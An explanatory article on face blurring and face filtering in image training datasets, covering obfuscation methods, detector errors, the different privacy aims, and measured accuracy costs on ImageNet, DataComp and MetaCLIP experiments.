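# Face blurring and face filtering in image training data: what they cost and what they protect

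## What are face blurring and face filtering, and why are they applied to training images?

Face blurring and face filtering are two ways to alter an image dataset before a model trains on it. Blurring keeps every picture but obscures the faces. Filtering removes any picture in which software detects a face. Dataset builders do this mostly to protect bystanders who happen to appear in a photograph of something else and never agreed to become training data.

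The standard example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers have used since 2009 to train and compare models that recognise objects. Its best-known part sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, only three of which (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player) are kinds of people. But many of the other pictures also show people, for example sitting in barber chairs, walking huskies or drinking beer. For *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2022) examined all 1,431,093 images and found at least one face in 17% of them, and 562,626 faces in total. Nearly 59% of the clothing pictures contain a face, compared with under 2% of the bird pictures.

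### Find the face, then hide it or drop the picture

Both treatments start with a face detector, a model that returns a rectangle (a "bounding box") and a confidence score for each face it finds but does not identify the person. The dataset's builder then chooses a minimum score and ignores any box below it. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DataComp*, set that threshold at 0.3 for CommonPool, a pool of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web, and relied on the detector alone. On ImageNet, Yang and colleagues ran Rekognition, Amazon's commercial detector, and then paid crowdworkers to correct the boxes until each covered the mouth, nose, eyes, forehead and cheeks, which is affordable for 1.4 million images.

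In filtering, the second step is to delete every image that has a box. *Multimodal C4* (2023) used this method to make mmc4-ff ("fewer faces"), a public version of its corpus of web page text with images assigned to individual sentences. *GLIDE* (2021) filtered more broadly, removing pictures that contained people from the training data for the version of its image generator that OpenAI released.

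Blurring needs a little more machinery. Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Blur*, a comparison of methods from Meta, give formulas for four kinds of obfuscation, and all four have the same shape:

$$X_{new} = X(1-M) + f(X)M$$

Here X is the image as a grid of pixel values, and M is a mask of the same size, with a 1 at every pixel inside a face box and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplication is pixel by pixel. The methods all keep the original pixels outside the boxes and replace those inside with the corresponding pixels of f(X), differing only in f.

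Gaussian blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, with weights that fall with distance along a bell curve. A wider curve blurs the face more. The averaging spreads information about the face across neighbouring pixels without destroying it, and Mahloujifar and colleagues found that an attacker can partly undo the blur that common software applies.

Pixelation cuts the picture into blocks and gives each block its average colour. If 64 blocks cover a face, only 64 colours remain of it, however sharp the original was. DP-Pix also adds random noise to each block's colour, and in its original form smooths the result with a blur. Larger blocks and more noise both hide more. The "DP" refers to differential privacy, a family of mathematical guarantees that limit how much an output can reveal about any one input.

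Overlaying is the bluntest method because f is one flat colour, so nothing inside the box survives. Yang and colleagues used the average colour of ImageNet, which is grey. Mahloujifar and colleagues used black and called the method "cropping", although the picture keeps its full frame. Some researchers paste in a computer-generated face instead, and *Evaluating the Impact of Data Anonymization on Image Retrieval* (2026) lists this among the methods that studies now compare. The result looks better, but its quality is limited by the model that generates the face, and that model has its own training data and possibly its own privacy problems.

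A mask of plain ones and zeros leaves a visible rectangle around each blurred face. Yang and colleagues avoid this by blurring the mask as well:

$$X_{new} = X(1-G(M)) + G(X)G(M)$$

where G is the Gaussian blur. Take a picture with a single face, in a box 60 pixels wide and 80 high, so that the diagonal is 100. They first push every side of the box outward by a tenth of the diagonal, which makes it 80 by 100. Then they blur both the image and the mask with a radius of 10, again a tenth of the diagonal. The blurred mask slides gradually from 1 in the middle of the box to 0 well outside it, and the new picture fades from smeared to sharp along with it. At the border of the enlarged box the mask stands at about one half. Without the enlargement, that half-original band would run along the edge of the face itself. When a picture holds several faces, the largest one sets the radius for all of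 them, so small faces in the background get more blur for their size. CommonPool's builders adopted the same procedure.

### Counting what the detector gets wrong

Every step after the first depends on the boxes. Suppose a pool holds 100 images, 20 of which show a face. The detector flags 22 images, of which 18 show a face and 4 don't (for example, a gorilla, two dogs and a doll). Its recall, the share of face images that it finds, is 18 out of 20, or 90%, so its miss rate is 10%. Its precision, the share of flagged images that show a face, is 18 out of 22, or 82%. Its overall accuracy is 94%, but that number overstates how well it works, since a detector that never flagged anything would score 80%.

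The four false alarms hardly matter for blurring, since blurring a gorilla's face harms nobody's privacy. The two misses are more serious because they leave clear faces in a dataset that people now believe to be clean. Gadre and colleagues therefore treat recall as more important than precision. False alarms matter more for filtering, since each one removes a whole picture. Lowering the confidence threshold generally raises recall but reduces precision, so a builder who filters has more reason to be cautious about lowering it.

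Even a 2% miss rate leaves 20 million missed images in a dataset of a billion. The miss rate also depends on whether a study counts faces or images. Gadre and colleagues count an image as a success only if their detector found every clearly visible face in it. If a detector finds nine of the ten clearly visible faces in a crowd scene, it has 90% recall by faces, but the image still counts as a miss.

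### What different models take from a picture

How much hiding faces harms a model depends on what the model learns to do. A classifier learns to assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, so faces matter only when they help identify the category. An image-text model such as CLIP learns from captioned pictures. It has one network for images and one for text, and training makes their representations of a picture and its own caption more similar than those of a picture and another picture's caption. If captions name people, learning to recognize faces helps the model match pictures to captions. A generator learns to produce new images that resemble its training images as a group, so it can also learn to reproduce the blur. Gadre and colleagues, who built CommonPool for image-text models, warn that blurring may do more harm when a model has to generate faces.

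Researchers score classifiers by accuracy, and image-text models usually by zero-shot accuracy, meaning accuracy on a test for which the model had no training examples. Accuracy doesn't work for image generators, because a new picture has no right answer to compare it with. Researchers usually score generators by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced.

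To compute FID, a researcher feeds a large set of real images and a large set of generated ones through Inception-V3, a classifier that learned from ImageNet, and reads off 2,048 numbers per image from its next-to-last layer. The researcher then summarises each set by the mean μ of those numbers and their covariance Σ, which records how they vary and how they vary together. With r for real and g for generated,

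$$FID = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + Tr\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The formula is friendlier with one number per image instead of 2,048. It then becomes the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the spreads (standard deviations). If the real images have mean 5 and spread 2, a generator with mean 6 and spread 2 scores 1. A generator that hits the mean exactly but draws the same picture every time has spread 0 and scores 4. Lower is better.

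Heusel and colleagues confirmed that FID rises steadily as images are blurred more heavily or have black rectangles added, but it is not quite ideal for measuring damage to faces. FID relies on a classifier trained on ImageNet, which has no category for "face" or "person". *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) mapped which parts of generated portraits affect the score most and found areas outside the face, where the classifier detected things like seat belts and bow ties. A generator could therefore draw poor faces with only a modest increase in FID.

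A lower FID also doesn't guarantee better individual images of anything else. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) still call FID the de facto standard, but they study a case in which it got worse while an automatic rating of the individual images improved. This happened when the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 took more steps to produce each image. About two thirds of the worsening came from the generated scenes drifting toward simpler compositions than the real ones.

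### From Street View to web-scale pools

Large-scale face blurring began with Google Street View. In May 2008, after a year of work, Google was testing automatic face blurring on its street photographs of Manhattan, according to The Register's *Google trials Street View face-blurring tech* (2008). In *Large-scale Privacy Protection in Google Street View*, Google engineers Frome, Cheung and colleagues (2009) argue that face detection was not yet a solved problem, because the best detectors of the day missed too many faces. They therefore tuned a detector to catch as many faces as possible, accepted many false alarms, and used a second stage to remove them. On test images, their system sufficiently blurred more than 89% of faces and 94–96% of licence plates.

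ImageNet appeared in the same year with its faces intact, and few people in the field seem to have minded for a decade. "80 Million Tiny Images," which introduced another dataset of the period, mentions in passing that 23% of the dataset's images contain people.

Prabhu and Birhane's (2020) criticism in *Large image datasets* changed this. They counted no consensual images in ImageNet or five other large collections. They rejected the common defence that the photographs carried Creative Commons licences, because such a licence settles copyright but does not give the consent of the person pictured. Some ImageNet categories, such as bikini and brassiere, include pictures that strangers took of women on beaches. Using commercial face search engines, Prabhu and Birhane easily traced people in such pictures to their real identities, including teachers, medical professionals and professors. They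 withheld the details to avoid adding to the harm.

Face obfuscation was one of several remedies they proposed, along with replacing such pictures with ones whose subjects had consented and been paid. They favoured DP-Blur, a method related to DP-Pix, but warned that any quick fix might only hide the problem. After press coverage of their draft, the curators of Tiny Images withdrew that dataset. The ImageNet team instead announced in March 2021 that it had built a face-blurred version of the 1,000-category set, and released the face annotations (ImageNet, 2021). Yang and colleagues found that blurring reduced classifiers' accuracy by less than one percentage point on average.

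Gadre and colleagues cite that small number in *DataComp*, where the download software for CommonPool blurs detected faces by default. As of late 2025, Mahloujifar and colleagues still describe Gaussian blur as the most popular method in industry.

### Protection from whom?

Dataset papers tend to justify face blurring and face filtering as protecting "privacy", but that word covers three different aims, and a method can serve one of them while doing little for the others.

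One aim is to protect people from whoever opens the dataset. Yang and colleagues are concerned that somebody will look at a photograph in ImageNet and recognise a neighbour. They see no point in stopping an attacker from working out what the training data contained, since researchers can download ImageNet freely. They offer no formal guarantee of privacy, because height and clothing can also reveal who a person is. CommonPool's blurring restrains only users who keep the default setting, because its builders distribute a table of web addresses and leave each user to fetch the pictures. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025), an audit of the pool, points out that a user can switch the blurring off with a parameter, and that anyone can use the published face boxes to extract the faces.

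A different aim is to protect people from the trained model, which may reproduce its training data for someone who never saw the dataset. Hong and colleagues describe attacks in which researchers prompted Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen with captions from the training set and got nearly identical copies of the training pictures, a problem known as memorisation. Blurring before training helps to a degree, since a copy of a blurred picture has a blurred face, but the copy still shows the body, the room and whatever the person was holding. OpenAI checked the filtered GLIDE model for copying by generating images for 30,000 prompts from its training set and inspecting those closest to the originals, and found none that faithfully reproduced a training picture.

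A model can pass that check without meeting the remaining aim, which is to keep a generator from depicting real people at all. It can copy no photograph and still draw a recognisable politician in a scene that never took place. OpenAI removed images of people from GLIDE's training data to reduce this kind of misuse, having named disinformation and deepfakes as risks of releasing the model without safeguards. Making a generator bad at depicting people serves this aim but also makes it unsuitable for portraits.

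Detector errors also matter differently for people browsing the dataset and for image generators. A detector that misses even one photograph of a bystander has failed to protect her, because somebody browsing the dataset may know her. A generator probably needs more than one picture of a person before it can draw that person's face on request, so the risk depends on how many clear photographs of the same person the detector misses. It can miss far more of a famous person than of a bystander, because the web has far more photographs of famous people.

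## Does blurring faces make image classifiers worse?

Blurring faces makes image classifiers slightly worse. When Yang and colleagues blurred the faces in ImageNet and trained 15 classifiers on the result, average accuracy fell from 70.0% to 69.4%. Most categories barely changed, but a few objects that people wear on or hold against their faces became much harder to recognise.

### Boxing half a million faces

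The experiment needed accurate face boxes to avoid blurring things that weren't faces. Most of Rekognition's false alarms on ImageNet were animal faces, and according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), dog breeds alone make up more than 10% of the dataset. Relying only on the detector would have blurred some of the heads that a classifier needs to tell a rottweiler from a Bernese mountain dog.

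Running the detector over the whole dataset took about a day and cost about $1,500. Crowdworkers then corrected its boxes in batches of 50 pictures. Yang and colleagues had deliberately drawn the boxes wrong on three pictures in each batch, and a worker who failed to fix two of these had to start the batch again.

The 562,626 faces are spread over 243,198 pictures. About 90% of those pictures contain fewer than five faces, but some pictures of sports crowds have 100, the most that Rekognition returns for one picture. The share of pictures with a face ranges from 97.5% for bridegroom to 0.1% for rock beauty, a fish. In 106 of the 1,000 categories, more than half the pictures contain a face. A few errors remained after the checking, and a few boxes aren't faces at all, because workers also boxed nudity and similar content under the same label. Those boxes hardly affect the totals, since even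 among the 1,350 bikini pictures, only 25 had one.

### Fifteen networks, three versions of ImageNet

Yang and colleagues then made two altered copies of ImageNet, one with blurred faces and one with grey rectangles over them. They trained 15 networks on each of the three versions, ranging from AlexNet, from 2012, to the much deeper and more accurate ResNet-152. They tested each network on pictures treated the same way as its training pictures.

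They also did every training run three times, each with a different random seed, for 135 runs in total. A seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the network's starting weights and the order in which it receives the pictures. The scores below are averages over the three seeds.

Networks tested on ImageNet usually get two scores. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test pictures for which the network's highest-scoring category matches the label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the label is among the five highest-scoring categories. The table shows results for five of the networks and the average of all 15.

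| Network | Top-1, original | Top-1, blurred | Top-1, overlaid | Top-5, original | Top-5, blurred | Top-5, overlaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.0 | 55.8 | 55.5 | 78.8 | 78.6 | 78.2 |
| MobileNet | 65.4 | 64.4 | 64.3 | 86.7 | 86.0 | 85.7 |
| VGG19 | 72.4 | 71.5 | 71.2 | 90.9 | 90.3 | 90.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.5 | 75.0 | 74.9 | 92.5 | 92.4 | 92.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 77.9 | 77.3 | 77.0 | 93.9 | 93.7 | 93.3 |
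| Average of 15 | 70.0 | 69.4 | 69.1 | 89.1 | 88.6 | 88.4 |

ImageNet's test here consists of 50,000 pictures, so the average top-1 loss from blurring comes to a little over 300 of them. Some individual drops are too small to mean much. AlexNet lost 0.2 points, and the standard error of its score on original pictures is 0.3. The consistency is more convincing: all 15 networks did worse with blurring, on both scores. If blurring made no difference, each network would be about as likely to gain as to lose, and 15 coin flips come up all tails only once in about 33,000 tries. (The networks share one set of test pictures, so they aren't quite independent flips.)

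The abstract reports a drop of no more than 1.0%, which is correct for top-5 accuracy, the measure Yang and colleagues specify in their conference slides. But all four networks in the VGG family lost 1.1 or 1.2 points of top-1 accuracy when grey rectangles covered the faces. ImageNet's 2021 announcement of the blurred version described "only marginal loss of accuracy", which seems fair for either score.

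Better networks don't seem to lose more accuracy when faces are obscured. The 15 networks are all convolutional, meaning that they slide small filters across the picture, but other designs are now serious alternatives. On their conference poster, Yang and colleagues added Swin-B, a transformer, which instead computes how strongly different patches of the picture should influence one another. Its top-1 accuracy was 83.5% on original pictures, 83.0% on blurred ones and 82.6% on overlaid ones. Swin-B was much more accurate than the convolutional networks and lost roughly the same amount, although one transformer is thin evidence about transformers in general.

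### Masks, harmonicas and snorkels

Blurring the face of somebody playing the harmonica also blurs the harmonica, whereas blurring a driver's face shouldn't make the car much harder to recognise. To see how much this overlap matters, Yang and colleagues measured the share of each object's bounding box that face boxes cover, averaged it over the pictures in each category, and compared it with the category's loss of accuracy.

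Faces cover about 25% of the average mask, and top-5 accuracy on masks fell by 8.71 points. For harmonicas, the overlap is 29% and the loss is 8.93 points. For snorkels, the overlap is slightly higher, at 31%, but the loss is only 6.00 points, perhaps because the network can still recognize them by the tube sticking up beside the head.

They also made heat maps showing which parts of a picture contributed most to ResNet-152's answer. In the examples they show, the maps of the original pictures highlight the mask or the harmonica. The maps of the blurred versions highlight other areas, and the model's answer is wrong. They chose these pictures as illustrations, so the maps show how the failure can happen but not how often it does.

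The total amount of blur also matters. Top-5 accuracy fell by 0.30 points in categories where blur covers less than 1% of the average picture, and by 4.04 points where it covers 8% or more. But top-5 loss has a correlation of 0.44 with blurred area and 0.46 with overlap. Squaring these correlations shows that each measure accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in loss between categories.

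Some of the rest must be noise, because each category has only 50 test pictures. A loss of 8.71 points on masks means the typical network got about four more of those 50 wrong. Averaging over 45 runs per treatment removes most of the random variation from training, but not the variation from which 50 mask pictures were chosen for the test.

Average accuracy is also a poor guide to performance on masks, because it covers 1,000 categories. The losses on mask, harmonica and snorkel together lower average top-5 accuracy by only 0.02 points. A network could fail on every mask and the average would barely change. For anyone who wants a classifier for masks, sunglasses or wind instruments, the losses for those categories are more useful than the average.

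### The husky puzzle

The biggest changes in the study were in two dog categories, even though most pictures in both contain no human face. With blurring, top-1 accuracy fell by 12.8 points on "Eskimo dog" and rose by 16.9 points on "Siberian husky".

Siberian huskies and Eskimo dogs look almost the same, and ImageNet's labels don't separate them cleanly. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), a study of the mistakes that remain on ImageNet, counts every Siberian husky as an Eskimo dog too in its labelling rules. For many of these pictures, a network gives both categories similarly high scores, so a small shift can change which one ranks first, and top-1 accuracy counts only that one. Yang and colleagues found that networks trained on original pictures lean towards "Eskimo dog", while those trained on blurred pictures lean towards "Siberian husky".

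If that's right, average accuracy over the two dog categories should hardly change. It rose from 48.6% to 50.6%, so blurring slightly helped, if anything. The same thing happens with "projectile, missile" and "missile", which *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) lists among the dataset's essentially duplicate categories. Accuracy fell by 13.9 points on one and rose by 14.2 on the other.

Top-5 accuracy mostly removes the problem, since a model's five guesses can include both labels. By that measure, accuracy fell by 0.4 points for Eskimo dog and rose by 0.2 for Siberian husky.

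Average precision removes it in a different way, by ignoring which label wins. To compute it for huskies, a researcher sorts all the test pictures by the network's husky score, walks down the list, and at each real husky notes what share of the pictures so far are real huskies. Average precision is the mean of those shares. With only two real huskies, ranked first and fourth, it would be

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{1}+\frac{2}{4}\right)=75\%$$

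Average precision for huskies depends on how pictures rank by their husky score. A picture keeps its place in that ranking even if its Eskimo dog score is a little higher, so a general tilt towards one label doesn't lower average precision. Blurring raised the average precision of both dog categories by half a point or less.

The explanation fits tubs less well. A bathtub is also a tub, and accuracy did shift between the two categories, falling 7.6 points for "tub" and rising 7.1 for "bathtub". But top-5 accuracy for "tub" also fell, by 3.8 points, and average precision fell for both categories. Blurring may have caused a real loss in addition to the swap, perhaps because people in bathtubs tend to have visible faces.

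The dog results also aren't fully explained, because nobody has shown what in the blurred pictures consistently shifts predictions towards "Siberian husky". Standard errors on the four dog scores are at most 1.8 points, so random variation between seeds can't account for swings of 13 and 17 points. The shift does no practical harm, but it shows that top-1 accuracy for one category can change by a large, repeatable amount without the network getting worse at recognizing the object.

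### Using the networks for something else

Many people use ImageNet only as a starting point. They take a network already trained on it, replace the last layer and continue training on a smaller dataset of their own, which is called fine-tuning. Blurring could in principle barely reduce accuracy on ImageNet and still make the network a poor starting point for fine-tuning.

Yang and colleagues found that blurring or overlaying the faces in ImageNet did not reduce the benefit of training a network on it before training on another dataset. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories such as horse and truck, and on SUN, which has 397 kinds of scene, such as bedroom and restaurant. On SUN, a ResNet-34 trained from scratch reached 40.3% accuracy. Training first on ImageNet raised that to 57.8% with the original images, 57.9% with blurred faces and 57.8% with overlaid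 faces. On CIFAR-10, the same three versions of ImageNet led to 96.9%, 97.0% and 97.1%.

ShuffleNet, a compact network designed for phones, is the exception among the four networks in these tests. Its accuracy on SUN fell from 51.2% to 50.4% with blurring and to 49.3% with overlaying, drops well outside the standard errors of 0.1 to 0.3 points. Both results were still far above the 33.8% it reached when trained from scratch. A small network may have less room to make up for what it didn't learn, but this is a guess, since AlexNet and ResNet-18 lost almost no accuracy.

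Neither CIFAR-10 nor SUN is about people, so these tests say little about tasks that are. (Their two remaining transfer tests, on PASCAL VOC and CelebA, do involve people.)

### Meta's repeat, and how much is luck

Later researchers mostly studied other tasks. *Evaluating the Impact of Data Anonymization on Image Retrieval* has a table of four earlier studies from 2022 to 2024, all on tasks such as outlining objects, detecting them or estimating a person's pose. Mahloujifar and colleagues at Meta published the main repeat of the ImageNet experiment in December 2025. They found the faces with RetinaFace, an automatic detector, and trained a ResNet-50 on five versions of ImageNet.

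| Treatment of faces | Top-1 | Change | Top-5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.85 | | 92.76 | |
| Gaussian blur | 74.98 | −0.87 | 92.36 | −0.40 |
| Pixelation (one block) | 75.36 | −0.49 | 92.45 | −0.31 |
| DP-Pix (4 × 4 blocks plus noise) | 75.33 | −0.52 | 92.53 | −0.23 |
| Overlaying (black) | 75.09 | −0.76 | 92.31 | −0.45 |

With blurring, ResNet-50 scored almost the same in both studies, 74.98% at Meta and 75.0% in the earlier study. It lost about twice as much accuracy at Meta (0.87 points, compared with 0.4), mostly because its score without blurring was higher there, at 75.85% compared with 75.5%.

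The ranking of the methods is also odd. Single-block pixelation fills each face box with the face's average colour. It removes nearly everything that blurring keeps, yet scored 0.38 points higher than blurring. Mahloujifar and colleagues conclude from all their tasks together that blurring preserves the most accuracy of the four methods, but on this task it ranked last on top-1 accuracy and third on top-5.

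Both oddities could be chance, because Mahloujifar and colleagues report one score per treatment, with no repeats over seeds, and scores vary even when only the seed changes. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 100 seeds and found a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. Picard (2021), in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, fine-tuned one pretrained network on ImageNet with 50 seeds and found a gap of half a point between the best and worst seeds. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that the standard deviation in Picard's experiment was also 0.1 points.

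A simple formula explains why the drift has roughly this size. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions*, found that fully trained networks make nearly independent errors: whether a run gets one picture wrong says almost nothing about whether it gets another one wrong. The variance of the error rate between runs is then

$$Var = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

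where n is the number of test pictures and ε is the share of runs that get picture i wrong. Suppose every one of ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures had a 25% chance of a wrong answer. The standard deviation would be 0.19 points. In practice it should be lower, since a picture that every run gets right, or every run gets wrong, adds nothing to the sum. Jordan checked the formula on CIFAR-10 with 60,000 training runs. It predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured one was 0.149.

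With a standard deviation of 0.1 for one run, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.14. The 0.87-point drop for blurring is about six standard deviations, and the 0.49-point drop for pixelation is more than three. Drops that large are unlikely to be due to chance, and they agree with the results for the 15 networks in the earlier study. Their exact sizes are less certain because all four comparisons use the same untreated run. If that run scored high by chance, every drop in the table is too large by the same amount.

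The evidence for ranking the four methods is weak. Blurring and overlaying differ by 0.11 points, and pixelation and DP-Pix by 0.03, which are negligible differences. The gap of 0.38 between pixelation and blurring is 2.7 standard deviations, but it's the largest of six possible gaps, and the largest of several can look significant by chance. The noise may also be bigger than 0.1 points. Yang and colleagues report a standard error of 0.2 points for ResNet-50 on original pictures over three seeds, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.35 for a single run. Three runs give a poor estimate, but if it's anywhere near right, noise could easily produce a gap of 0.38.

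A lucky seed's advantage doesn't carry over to new pictures, either. Jordan split the CIFAR-10 test set in two and picked the quarter of runs that did best on one half. On the other half, those runs beat the average by only 0.02 points. If pixelation's lead over blurring is this kind of luck, it would vanish on a new set of pictures. Training with five or ten seeds per treatment would settle the question.

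All these differences are also small compared with the effects of other choices a developer makes. Wightman and colleagues found that published scores for the same ResNet-50, before their own improvements, ranged from 75.2% to 79.5% depending on how developers had trained it. A developer who loses 0.7 points to blurring can probably recover them with a better training recipe. Blurring would still lower accuracy, though, because the same recipe would presumably help with unblurred images too.

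### Clear faces at test time

In the main experiment, networks trained on images with blurred faces were also tested on images with blurred faces. Real users won't blur their photos first. The main results can't rule out that a network trained only on blurred faces would do worse on clear ones.

Yang and colleagues tested the networks on original pictures in an appendix. Networks trained on blurred pictures averaged 69.1% top-1 and 88.4% top-5 accuracy, against 70.0% and 89.1% for networks trained on originals. Blurring therefore lowers top-1 accuracy by about 0.9 points when the faces are clear at test time, compared with about 0.7 points when they are blurred. MobileNet lost the most, at 1.4 points. The results on clear faces are more relevant to a developer who plans to use the classifier on ordinary photographs, and the loss is still small.

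They also tested the reverse mismatch, using altered pictures to test 24 off-the-shelf networks trained on the originals. Blurring the faces lowered average top-5 accuracy from 90.7% to 89.9%, and covering them with bright blue rectangles lowered it to 89.2%. Mahloujifar and colleagues specify unaltered test pictures for their image-text models but don't say which kind they used for ResNet-50, so it's unclear which of the earlier results theirs should match.

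The appendix gives only averages over all 1,000 categories, so it doesn't show why accuracy on masks fell by 8.71 points on blurred test pictures. The network may have learned less about masks because they were blurred in its training pictures, or it may have learned to recognize masks well and fail only when the test picture is blurred. On unblurred photographs, the loss would remain or even grow in the first case and mostly disappear in the second. Testing the existing networks on unblurred pictures of masks, harmonicas and snorkels would distinguish between these explanations without any new training. For networks trained on overlaid faces, the appendix gives no scores on original pictures.

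In a newer study, *Unsafe2Safe*, Dinh and Jin (2026) tested a different kind of anonymisation. They fine-tuned classifiers on pictures in which software had replaced people's faces or bodies with synthetic ones, then tested them on unaltered pictures. On Caltech101, a set of object pictures, accuracy was 94.3% without replacement and 94.6% and 94.8% with two replacement tools. On Indoor67, a set of indoor scenes, it was 83.9% without replacement and 84.0% with either tool. The Indoor67 gain is two pictures out of 1,340, so it's best read as no difference.

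Dinh and Jin also tried their own, more thorough method, which alters anything in an image that might identify someone, including posters and notices. Accuracy on Indoor67 then fell by 3 to 7 points, depending on the text that guided the changes. However, replacing a face with a synthetic one disrupts an image much less than blurring the face, and neither dataset is well suited to testing the effect on objects that usually appear next to a face, such as harmonicas.

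## Does blurring faces make image-text models worse?

Blurring faces seems to make image-text models slightly worse at recognising objects. In two studies that trained CLIP models with and without face blurring, blurring lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points. Neither study tested whether the models could still recognise a public figure or read an expression, the tasks that blurring should harm most.

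### Captions that need a face

ImageNet's labels hardly ever depend on who somebody is or how they feel, but web captions sometimes do. For example, a photograph might have the caption "Serena Williams smiles at Wimbledon". Blurring her face hides the smile and may hide who she is, so the model can't learn from the picture everything that the caption correctly describes.

CLIP's training objective makes the problem concrete. At each step the model receives a batch of N pictures with their N captions and has to match them up. The penalty for picture i is

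$$L_i=-\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{n=1}^{N}\exp(s_{in}/\tau)}$$

where s with the subscripts i and n is the similarity between the model's representations of picture i and caption n, and τ is a learned number that controls how sharply the model favours the best match. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption, so certainty in the right answer brings the penalty to zero. A matching term does the same for each caption across all the pictures.

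Now suppose the batch also contains "Venus Williams smiles at Wimbledon", and both sisters are wearing white on the same court. A model that can recognise the sisters can bring the penalty close to zero when their faces are clear. If the faces are blurred, the best it can do on average is give each caption a probability of one half, for a penalty of log 2 (about 0.69), unless it memorises the individual pictures.

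Most cases are less clear-cut, because a shirt number or a nameplate on a podium can also identify someone. A model can learn a name from such clues, but that won't help it identify the same person in a plain portrait.

Many web captions also ignore the face. According to *GPTFace* (2025), the captions in LAION-Face, a collection of web pictures in which a detector found faces, are frequently unrelated to those faces. In *Learning Transferable Facial Emotion Representations from Large-Scale Semantically Rich Captions*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that these captions average 12 words and seldom describe emotion. Blurring a face removes nothing useful if the caption is about something else, such as the price of a hat. Most pictures in CommonPool contain no face at all.

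### DataComp's four training runs

Gadre and colleagues tested the effect of blurring at the "medium" scale of their benchmark, where a small CLIP model (ViT-B/32) trains on 128 million captioned pictures, counting repeats. They selected the training data with two filters, both using an existing CLIP model's score for how well a caption fits its picture. One filter kept pairs with English captions and a score above 0.3, and the other kept the best-scoring 30% of all pairs. They then trained a model on each selection with and without blurring.

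| Filter | Faces | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average over test suite (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.3, English | Clear | 20.9 | 24.6 |
| Score above 0.3, English | Blurred | 19.6 | 24.3 |
| Best-scoring 30% | Clear | 28.7 | 30.1 |
| Best-scoring 30% | Blurred | 28.2 | 29.8 |

Gadre and colleagues write that blurring affects performance "negligibly". This fairly describes the average, which fell by about 1% of its value under both filters. It is less apt for ImageNet, where the model lost about 6% of its correct answers under the English filter (1.3 points out of 20.9) and about 2% under the other filter.

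Other choices at this scale affect ImageNet accuracy as much as blurring does, or more. Doubling the batch size while processing the same number of pictures lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 2.1 points, depending on the filter. Switching from the English filter to the 30% filter raised it by 7.8 points. Blurring is therefore a minor decision for someone who only wants a better score on ImageNet. But each combination has only one score, so it's hard to tell whether blurring really does more harm under the English filter or that model's score was low by chance.

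The average loss of 0.3 points is also hard to interpret because it doesn't show how the loss was spread across the suite's 38 tests, which include satellite photographs and slides of tumour tissue, where faces are irrelevant. The losses add up to about 11 points. Every test could have lost a little, or one test could have lost all 11 points while the others didn't change.

The order of the steps may also make blurring look slightly more harmful than it needs to be. CommonPool's builders calculated the caption scores before any blurring, so the two models in each comparison were trained on the same pairs. This makes the comparison fair, but a filter applied to unblurred images can keep a celebrity's portrait because the face matches the name in the caption, and blurring then removes that match. Filtering after blurring would probably drop some of those pairs.

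The models trained on blurred images also saw some clear faces. Hong and colleagues estimate that CommonPool's detection tool missed 102 million images with real faces. Blurring might have hurt performance slightly more if the tool had caught every face.

### Five versions of MetaCLIP

A model with 20% or 30% accuracy on ImageNet is weak, and blurring might affect a stronger model differently. Mahloujifar and colleagues ran a much larger test with MetaCLIP, Meta's attempt to reconstruct OpenAI's undisclosed method for choosing CLIP's training data. They trained a ViT-B/32 from scratch on 2.1 billion captioned pictures, once with clear faces and once with each kind of obfuscation. Each run processed 12.8 billion pairs, a hundred times as many as DataComp's medium scale. They tested all five models on unaltered pictures.

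| Test | Clear faces | Blurring | Pixelation (one block) | DP-Pix | Overlaying (black) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 64.83 | 64.35 (−0.48) | 64.83 (0.00) | 64.67 (−0.16) | 64.38 (−0.45) |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.10 | 90.97 (−1.13) | 92.90 (+0.80) | 92.99 (+0.89) | 91.74 (−0.36) |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.75 | 70.64 (−2.11) | 72.65 (−0.10) | 71.76 (−0.99) | 71.95 (−0.80) |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 35.52 | 38.98 (+3.46) | 35.50 (−0.02) | 37.30 (+1.78) | 32.94 (−2.58) |

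Blurring lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.48 points, or 0.7% of the correct answers. *Demystifying CLIP Data* (2023), which introduced MetaCLIP, gives a standard deviation between seeds of 0.1 points for a model of this size, about the same as for ResNet-50. The loss is small, but it is probably real because it is well above that variation.

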